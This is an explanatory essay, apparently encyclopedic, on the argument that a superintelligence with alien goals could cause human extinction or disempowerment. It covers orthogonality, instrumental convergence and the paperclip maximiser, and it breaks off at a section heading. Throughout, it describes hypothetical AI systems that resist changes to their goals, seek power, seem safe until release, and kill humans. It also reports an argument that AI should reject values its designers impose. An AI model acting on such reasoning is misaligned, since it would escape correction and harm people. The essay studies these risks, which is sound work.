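# Superintelligent machines that are not human-like, and the risk they pose to humanity

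## What a superintelligence that is not human-like would be, and the argument in outline

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would greatly outperform the best humans in virtually all domains that matter. Nobody has built one, though some leading AI companies openly aim to build general-purpose systems with human-level ability. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, or take control of the future from humans, without any malice. In their view, it would be enough for the machine to be far more capable than people and to pursue goals that take little account of them.

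In their review of the philosophical debate, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found little consensus on how likely such a catastrophe is. Some theorists they cover consider human extinction the default outcome of advanced AI, others think disaster is unlikely but worth guarding against, and others doubt that the risk is high enough even to justify precautions. They advise readers to treat the arguments as showing that catastrophe is plausible, but as falling well short of proof.

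### Basic terms

By definition, a superintelligence must outperform humans by a wide margin and across a wide range of tasks. A pocket calculator is far better at long division than anyone alive, but it lacks breadth because it can do almost nothing else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used a very similar definition to exclude Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He also excluded the scientific community, which achieves things no individual could, because it is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

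In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) rates a machine's performance within a domain on a finer scale, as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time), strongly superhuman, or optimal. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The optimal category covers games like noughts and crosses, where a careful child can force a draw and no intellect could do better.

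An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A commuter who finds the bridge closed and takes the tunnel is acting as an agent, but even a detailed road map is not an agent. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) describes an agent as whatever sits between perception and action and decides what to do, with or without a body. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, including unfamiliar ones.

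Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would have to be an agent, and Bales and colleagues set out both sides. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that systems that pursue goals competently will be the most useful for complicated real-world work, so developers will either build them on purpose or get them as a by-product of training. Eric Drexler, an engineer, answers that people can and should build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. So far, AI companies have sold agents, as Carlsmith expected.

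An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone feels a drive to file one, but most people do, to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about.

A system is aligned if it has the goals that its developers intend and that people could accept, and misaligned if it lacks them. A financial adviser who earns a commission on every sale may be clever and courteous but still misaligned with the client, and being cleverer only makes the problem worse. Misalignment differs from misuse, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) limits to cases in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. In such cases the system may work exactly as designed. The argument about superintelligence concerns misalignment,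 so it would apply even if every developer and user meant well.

### The space of possible minds

"Not human-like" is vague, and one way to make it more precise starts with the computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper, *The structure of the space of possible minds*. Sloman thought it fruitless to divide the world into things with minds and things without. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, he proposed instead to survey what different systems can and cannot do. These would include human adults and infants, chimpanzees, mice, and machines running different programs, with thermostats and engine governors among the simplest. Sloman expected the survey to reveal a space with many sharp breaks and many extremes, rather than a single scale with humans at the top. Yampolskiy (2014) notes in *The Universe of Minds* that, after the survey, Sloman wanted researchers to work out which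 underlying mechanisms produce which abilities.

Later writers used the idea to show how small a part of the space of possible minds humans occupy. In Yudkowsky's version of the map, which Yampolskiy quotes, a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and other possible minds fill the rest of a huge sheet. Bostrom makes the same point with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but someone looking at their brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose. The difference seems large because people are used to comparing humans only with other humans.

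The sheer size of the space of possible minds proves little. Yampolskiy shows that there are infinitely many possible minds by taking a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it, changing the favourite to N + 1, and repeating. The minds this produces are almost identical. Engineers also work in only one region of the space, with particular methods and with data that people produced, rather than picking a mind at random. The variety of possible minds is a good reason to stop assuming that an artificial mind must resemble a human one, but no reason to assume that the resemblance must be slight.

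Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, plots human-likeness against capacity for consciousness in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). A brick is lowest on both. Bees, octopuses and cats are easier to place than a machine because they have bodies in the same world as people and share a biological heritage with them. A chatbot built on a large language model, an AI system trained to predict text, is harder to place. Its command of language is very human-like, but in other respects it is more exotic than any of these animals. Shanahan puts it at the edge of an empty region he calls the "void of inscrutability".

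That region would contain things with a high capacity for consciousness and almost no likeness to humans. Shanahan leaves it empty because, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from how people use them about creatures they can live alongside and make some sense of. If a machine behaved in complex ways that nobody could ever make sense of, those words would not apply to it, and it would belong next to the brick, if it belonged on the map at all. Many philosophers would object that such a machine might still have experiences that are forever hidden from us, but Shanahan considers this a mistake about language.

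The argument about danger does not depend on where a machine belongs on Shanahan's diagram. Shanahan calls the diagram philosophically problematic and its purpose purely rhetorical. Neither axis measures what a system can do or what it is trying to bring about, and he says complexity would need its own axis. An inscrutable machine could therefore be in the same corner as the brick and still be the most powerful thing on Earth.

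### Three senses of "alien"

A system can differ from people in its thinking, its behaviour or its goals. Its thinking is alien if it reaches its results by processes unlike those of a human mind. Its behaviour is alien if people find what it does strange and struggle to interact with it. Its goals are alien if no ordinary human culture would recognise its final goals as worth pursuing, or if those goals give human welfare little or no weight. Bostrom drew part of this distinction in 2003, when he separated unhumanlike motives from an unhumanlike psyche, and four familiar cases show why the distinction matters.

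An octopus is alien mainly in how it thinks. Its ancestors split from ours so long ago that, in the words of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in Eurozine's *Intelligence is everywhere*, "evolution built minds twice over". Its behaviour is easier to understand. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, rates the octopus as only mildly exotic, because a diver can follow it, look it in the eye and put new objects within its reach. Studies of its behaviour and nervous system persuaded the UK Parliament to recognise it in law as a sentient being in 2022. Its goals are familiar too, since it seeks food and avoids injury. Bostrom would expect similarly familiar goals in an intelligent extraterrestrial, because evolution would also have shaped it, and concludes that an AI's motives could be far less human-like than an extraterrestrial's.

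A chess engine chooses its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does. Playing chess is ordinary behaviour, and winning is an ordinary goal on its own. But the engine gives no weight to anything else, so it would play on in the same way if its opponent were having a heart attack. Its goals are therefore alien by the definition above, and they are harmless only because the engine can do nothing but move chess pieces. A system that pursued a goal just as single-mindedly and was able to act anywhere could be dangerous.

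A fluent chatbot seems familiar on the surface, but Shanahan describes what goes on underneath as "radically exotic". The model generates text piece by piece and is best thought of as playing many possible characters at once, all of them consistent with the conversation so far. A user can rewind the conversation and take a different branch. An operator could pause the computation between two words for a year without changing the reply. We cannot infer from the system's friendly manner or its odd machinery what outcomes it would bring about if it had the means.

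Shanahan doubts that a simple chatbot has desires, and regards its stated wish to survive as role play. He adds that the distinction between role play and real desire matters less once the system can act, because the emails it sends and the purchases it makes are real. A person who loses their savings as a result is harmed just as much if the system was only role-playing.

A human tyrant has a human brain, human manners and ambitions familiar to every culture, such as glory or revenge. Tyrants are dangerous because they combine great power with disregard for their victims' welfare, and in that disregard alone their goals meet the definition of alien ones. Bales and colleagues cite the historical record of such people in reply to the suggestion that a highly intelligent system would reflect on its dangerous goals and abandon them. If intelligent humans have threatened large parts of humanity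 without abandoning their goals in this way, it is hard to see why machines would be different.

Bostrom sees nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. Such a system might think in ways stranger than any octopus does and still be safe to live beside. The danger of a very capable system depends on the outcomes it works towards. Strangeness matters indirectly, because it makes it harder for people to tell what those outcomes are and notice a mistake in time.

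Bales and colleagues stress that the argument requires AI systems only to be very good at tasks that help in gaining power, not to become conscious, be persons or have humanlike beliefs and desires. Shanahan suspects that general intelligence does not require consciousness, and can imagine a machine that is aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. If such a machine planned well, its lack of inner life would not protect anyone who stood in its way.

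### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. **People can build a superintelligence, and it would outmatch them.** It would do better than the best humans at science, strategy, persuasion and whatever else bears on who gets their way.
2. **Intelligence does not guarantee good values.** This rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
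3. **The goals that present methods produce would differ from ours in ways that matter.** Developers shape an AI system by training it, and what it learns to pursue may not be what they had in mind.
4. **Most such goals give a system reason to seek power.** Bostrom's name for the underlying idea is instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental ones, such as survival and resources.
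5. **The result would be extinction or disempowerment.** Disempowerment means the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive.

Grey and Segerie explain why the last premise includes outcomes that people might survive. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and civilisation can still recover. An existential risk is one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. After either extinction or permanent disempowerment, nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

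Bostrom gave the best-known example, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning designers gave it this goal by mistake. It understands that nobody wants so many paperclips, but this gives it no reason to stop. It resists any attempt to change its goal, because a changed goal would mean fewer paperclips. Without malice toward anyone, it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

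The example shows that the premises fit together but does little to show that they are true. Most importantly, it doesn't show what goals real systems will have. Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, argue that real goals will come out of human intentions, technical limits and particular training materials, so knowing what an agent might do with a goal drawn from the whole range of conceivable ones is of limited use. They want defenders of the argument to say more about the goals that future systems are likely to develop, or else explain why we should expect those goals to be effectively arbitrary. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, the only one of the five about how people actually build AI.

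The argument needs every one of its premises, so a sceptic has to refute only one. Defenders reply that some premises claim more than the argument needs. A single overwhelming intellect is one way machines could gain power, and Bales and colleagues list two others. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of merely capable systems might together achieve what none could alone. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when an army gives AI control of its drones.

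The five premises also leave unstated the assumption that somebody would build such a system. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have objected that humans design AI systems and can design safe ones, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. Bales and colleagues reply that designers can rule out only the misbehaviour they foresee, and that a system might appear safe during development but become dangerous after release. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence first would encourage both to cut corners on safety, and that the winner might then lose control of the system it had built.

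### Where the argument came from

The premises date from different times. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a version of the first in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said little about what the machines would do with that control.

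The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machines might outstrip people. A machine good enough at design could design a better machine, and so on. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good expected this "explosion" to end either in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Six years later he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and called it the last invention that people need ever make. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

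Good was enthusiastic about ultraintelligent machines, though modern readers tend to take his condition as a warning. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good made the shrewd guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and also guessed that man would probably make it "in his own image".

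Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave up that last assumption in the early 2000s. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's early writing about "friendly" AI. Yudkowsky liked to cite the covers of old science-fiction magazines on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. The artist had apparently never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom repeats the example in the 2012 paper that named the orthogonality thesis and set it beside instrumental convergence, and his book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public two years later. Bostrom's early view was closer to Good's than one might expect. His paper with the paperclip example ends by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

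### Whether anyone can build a superintelligence

All of this would matter little if superintelligence were out of reach, and for most of the history of AI many sensible people saw no path to it. The field's record gave them good reason. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Neither happened, and the field went through repeated cycles of hype and disappointment.

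The doubts continued after today's dominant methods arrived. In 2018 Shanahan, then also working at the AI company DeepMind, thought that human-level AI was still a long way off. He had run DeepMind's game-playing program in his own laboratory and watched it learn Space Invaders. For hours the gunship was "utterly useless". The program eventually became very good, but it never seemed to grasp the game in terms of objects and rules.

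A further doubt is whether machines that reached human level would go far beyond it. Good's explosion needs each generation of machines to find large improvements for the next, and these may become scarce. Yampolskiy, who is not sceptical about the danger, thinks a self-improving mind would very likely find many improvements at first and fewer with every generation. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, single out David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) as perhaps one of the two strongest pieces arguing against it. They also record the objection that even the most brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything.

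However, there is no obvious reason why human ability should be the limit. Bostrom notes that a digital mind could run on better hardware, rewrite its own code and copy itself at almost no cost, none of which a biological brain can do. Rendall and colleagues add that for more than a decade developers have been able to steadily improve performance by using more data and computing power, and that AI agents now do a crucial part of the programming in AI development, which may be the early stage of the cycle Good described. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Minsky's example is a reason to treat such dates as uncertain, but not to think superintelligence is impossible, and the premise doesn't specify a date.

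By December 2026, informed people disagreed about how close AI was to human level. Rendall and colleagues report that, in recent years, people have come to expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks much sooner than they once did. Many now expect this within a decade, and a few say it has already happened.

Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, not scientifically rigorous and often off target. AI abilities advance unevenly, so a system short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively. They also cite extensive evidence that a clever adversary can manipulate even the most advanced systems.

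So no existing system is a superintelligence on Yudkowsky's scale, which requires strongly superhuman or optimal performance in every domain. But it has become hard to argue that no path to one is in sight, because the program Shanahan watched reached human level or better at many of its games, and systems built on the same family of methods now help to develop their own successors.

The pace is harder to judge. Good's intelligence explosion would require machines that are capable at every stage of AI research, and a system that was strong at programming but weak elsewhere would leave the slowest stages to people. Uneven ability is therefore a better reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive suddenly than to doubt that it will arrive at all.

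## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

If people build a superintelligence, a great deal will depend on its goals. A common hope is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to behave well. Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this as an unspoken assumption about AI. It is somewhat plausible, because people sometimes behave better after thinking harder about ethics, and many believe that humanity has grown kinder as it has learned more.

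The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues the opposite case using the example of a cruise missile. Nobody expects the missile's trigger to refuse to fire because people will die, and in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. If it would, something in the added intelligence must explain the refusal. Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to make people who expect intelligent machines to be benevolent argue for that view instead of treating it as the default.

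### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom wrote the standard statement of Armstrong's position in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, like those of a graph. If intelligence ran along the bottom and final goals up the side, more or less every point would represent a possible agent.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's version of the idea, also excludes goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even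 and odd.

The main reason to believe the thesis is that working out how to reach a goal is separate from having it. In an example from Arbital, aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble earning the money. They would look for cheap steel, build factories and keep eating so that they could work. They would only have to answer factual questions about how many paperclips each plan would yield. A machine able to answer the same questions could follow the same plans without being paid, because it wanted paperclips.

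Bostrom also draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts, even moral ones, would not by itself give a machine new desires. But Hume's view is controversial, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never form the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

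Some philosophers define "rational" to include having sensible goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom doesn't object to Parfit calling this irrational, since the man might still plan brilliantly. One could likewise refuse to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent, but as Arbital points out, if it could do engineering on the scale of a star, the label would not change what it did.

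### Why the paperclip maximiser does not change its mind

The machine in Bostrom's example could know more about ethics than any philosopher. It could predict exactly what people would say as it dismantled their cities, and it might explain better than they could why it ought to stop. But it would treat all of this as information about how humans behave, useful mainly for anticipating resistance.

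On Arbital's account, a paperclip maximizer works out which action leads to more paperclips, without considering what is right or justified. It therefore has no moral disagreement with us, and its behaviour would not be evidence that morality is a matter of taste. Someone can believe that killing people for paperclips is objectively wrong and still expect the machine to do it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine would rarely give up its goal of making paperclips, even if it questioned whether they were worth wanting. Suppose that something prompts it to compare this goal with preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard to choose between the two, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. It would therefore choose the goal that leads to more paperclips, which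 is nearly always the one it already has.

Good people also use their current values to judge whether to change them. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he opposes murder now and foresees that he would commit it if he took the pill, and few people would say he had failed to think it through.

An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that can read the paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The stronger machine will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, but will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The maximiser calculates that obeying will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom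 adds that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would dare to trade with it. In both cases the agent adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one. An agent that started out wanting to become compassionate would also improve on reflection, but that wish would have to come from somewhere.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that stopped making paperclips for that reason never had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal was to make them until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. The thought experiment shows how an agent with one fixed goal would behave, but not whether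 the agents that engineers build will have one.

### Possible, easy or likely

People often treat three separate claims about such minds as one. The possibility claim is that a superintelligence with alien goals could exist. The ease claim is that it would be about as easy to build as one with any other goals. The likelihood claim is that somebody will probably build it.

Bostrom's arguments concern what is possible. He says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. What Arbital calls the weak form of the thesis is likewise only that at least one possible agent design pursues a given goal. Particular designs may be unable to pursue it.

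The strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as stated on Arbital, is that a paperclip maximiser need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own nature, and that it would find working out how to make more paperclips no harder than would an equally able mind that was paid to do it. Unlike the ease claim, this describes the finished mind and doesn't address how hard it is to make one. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly concedes that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build in than human-like values. Training on human writing may have made human-like values the easier of the two, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't help decide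 whether it has.

The large number of conceivable goals that are bad for humans does not establish the likelihood claim either, because engineers do not pick goals at random. Someone can consistently believe both that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that the chance of anyone building one is one in a billion.

The danger requires the possibility claim and a modest version of the likelihood claim, that there is a chance too large to ignore that developers will end up with a superintelligence whose goals are harmful. It does not require the ease claim, just as engineers worry about collapsing bridges without supposing that a bad bridge is exactly as easy to build as a good one. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the thesis means that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, and so it is a reason to avoid extreme confidence before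 we release a very capable system. Evidence that harmful goals are likely has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from how developers train AI.

If the possibility claim is true and intelligence leaves goals open, people can also build a superintelligence that is kind. But according to Arbital, if they try and fail, the machine will not become kind on its own.

### One word, two kinds of intelligence

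A critic of this premise therefore has to show that intelligence rules out harmful goals, or at least makes them very unlikely. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) think that the standard argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept the first premise for general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which a machine would need to escape human control. They accept the second for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that something else has set.

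In Müller and Cannon's example, a chess program would have to step outside the game to become a threat, and notice that electricity, money and its opponent's psychology affect its chances of winning. They call this widening the frame and regard it as a central feature of general intelligence. An adult widens the frame when she lets a small child win, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could widen its frame far enough to threaten humanity could not widen it a little more and ask whether winning matters.

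Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. To Müller and Cannon, it seems arbitrary that the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

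Häggström replies that the machine could consider each of these thoughts without concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing so. One of the listed thoughts is that killing all humans has "negative utility", everything else being equal. This is false if utility means Go victories. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, or obedience to the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that the thought is true and still kill all humans, because it is not trying to increase either of them.

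Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments answers the charge of ambiguity, because that ability is enough for a machine to outmatch people and includes the ability to think about ethics. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and sometimes would, but he denies that reflection would normally lead it to change them.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people think about their aims and change their lives as a result. Häggström suspects that people do this more out of confusion than intelligence. In his view, they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one thing after another until something fits. He thinks the closest human equivalent to the paperclip maximiser is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

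He may be right about people, but the point also counts against him. Humans are the most capable general intelligences we know, and they manage without clear final goals. A superintelligence might be like them, with goals that shifted as it thought. That would be reassuring only if there were some reason for the goals to shift towards human welfare, and the ability to reflect does not by itself provide one. Müller and Cannon say they could well be wrong, and that even purely instrumental AI might do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

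### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Moral realists can offer such a reason. They believe that some moral claims, much like mathematical claims, are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, a superior reasoner would discover these truths and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses this idea to argue against trying to control AI at all. It claims that a machine that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would reject any values they imposed on it as if it were a mere tool.

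Häggström is sceptical of moral realism but takes it seriously. He says that for greater intelligence to bring better values, there must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it must be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that, if it holds, most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximiser fails.

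The last requirement is the hardest to meet. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) examines whether it could be met by moral internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily brings motivation with it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who hold both views is probably smaller than the product of these figures, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

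Dung grants the strongest version of internalism anyway and asks what it implies about an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that when she calls something wrong, she isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, because she doesn't fully mean the word or lacks the concept. Similarly, if a superintelligence says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it never made a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

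A moral realist could go further and claim that grasping moral truth would change any mind's desires, which would contradict the orthogonality thesis. Defenders of this claim would have to explain what mechanism in a machine would cause the change, and why engineers couldn't build an equally capable machine without that mechanism. The second point has so far been hard to argue for, because contractors hired by aliens to make paperclips, for example, would seem to need no moral insight to do their work.

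Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the facts and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system that became highly intelligent would tend to acquire moral abilities too, and engineers could not easily remove them without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that this concerns abilities, while the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. A machine might give better answers than anyone about what it ought to do and have no interest in doing it. A confidence trickster, for example, needs a good sense of what other people consider fair but uses it to cheat them.

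Dung's distinction is enough to defend the possibility claim. Railton could still be right about likelihood, if systems that learn to understand morality usually learn to care about it too. Whether they do depends on what happens in actual training, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

Even if every part of the Tall Order were true, people might not like the result. Dan Hendrycks notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the hope also depends on the true morality being good for humans when AIs apply it. In a case from *Superintelligence* that Häggström retells, Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing that matters. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reason to rearrange all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be a poor use of the material. Bostrom suggested a compromise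 in which humans give up nearly the whole accessible universe and keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

Moral realism is a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, but how much depends on how probable one finds the Tall Order. Someone who gives the Tall Order a one-in-five chance can lower their estimate by at most a fifth, and by less if acting on the true morality might harm humans.

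### Whether intelligence and values grow together

Dung says that critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that an agent must have certain final goals to have, or to learn, certain abilities. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, comes close to attempting this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival, growth and reproduction. A berry's bitter taste, for example, is both a negative evaluation and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Eyesight picks out dangers and opportunities, and largely ignores the background.

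Heylighen argues that no intelligence could do without filters of this kind. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess, and the difficulty of telling which are relevant is known as the frame problem. Heylighen argues that a machine that judged everything by a single goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities. In his view, large language models avoid this because they learn from human text which next steps are plausible, and they absorb human values in the process. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

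The chess example works against Heylighen's argument. Chess programs face the same 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences and beat every human, because they can estimate which positions are promising without following each line to its end. They make these estimates in order to win, which requires no goodwill towards the opponent. A filter for relevance has to pick out what bears on an agent's goals, whatever they are. To be dangerous, a machine would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it. It would not have to foresee every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, as Heylighen suggests a single-minded machine would.

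Heylighen also makes a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. He says that a language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would never propose feeding people into it, because almost nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. This claim covers only one way of building AI, and it bears on how likely harmful goals are without showing that they are impossible. If a developer forced such a system to maximise a single quantity, Heylighen expects that it would look for loopholes and become less creative. He thinks it astronomically unlikely that the system would become powerful enough to wipe out humanity.

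His account of evolution gives little reason to expect that values that develop alongside intelligence will be kind. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces the human appetite for wealth, power and status to it. AI reassures him because developers and users select it for being useful. By his account, then, values reflect the process that produced them, and the products of evolution are not reliably gentle with outsiders. Bostrom thought that intelligent aliens from a social species might well be loyal to their group, but humans would not belong to it. The second route to shared morality in *Against Coercion*, in which AI takes over the values that evolution gave humans, would also pass on the flaws in those values.

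Other evolutionary critics expect no kindness at all. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but disputes that a trivial goal would survive as a machine became ever more intelligent. "Paperclip" is a rough human concept, so a machine with the goal of making paperclips would have to keep translating the word into new terms as it revised its picture of physics. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not need to do this and might win. One objection is that a machine with a trivial goal could gain control early and shut its rivals out. The essay replies that keeping control forever would itself demand more and more intelligence.

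All this is speculation, since nobody has yet watched self-improving machines compete over long periods. If it is right, the winning machine would not be a paperclip maximizer, but it would still be dangerous. The winner predicted in the essay might be indifferent to whether people survive, and its goals would be alien by any reasonable standard.

### What survives of the premise

The possibility claim still holds, though intelligence and goals may be less independent in practice than the image of two axes at right angles suggests. Häggström credits Armstrong with a picture that allows for this, in which an agent revises its goals as it reflects, until they stop changing. The agent could end up with almost any goals if the orthogonality thesis is right, but with only one possible set if the Tall Order is true. There may instead be a limited number of possible end points, some good for people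 and some terrible, and developers would have to start the system close to a good one.

Developers can train a system to excel at almost any score in a video game, however pointless. Nobody has shown that they could train the breadth of ability a superintelligence needs using just any goal, and Dung leaves this question open. Even if some goals would not work, there is no particular reason to expect all the harmful ones to be among them. Developers therefore cannot count on a machine's intelligence to correct a mistake in its goals, and the size of the danger depends on which goals their training methods instil.

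## Whether AI trained on human writing would have alien goals

Today's most capable AI systems are built on large language models, which first learn from an enormous quantity of text that people wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this training will not pass on the writers' values in any way that matters once a system becomes superintelligent. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. That thesis depends in large part on the claim that the machine's goals would be alien, and existing systems offer some evidence about whether they would be.

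### Grown, not designed

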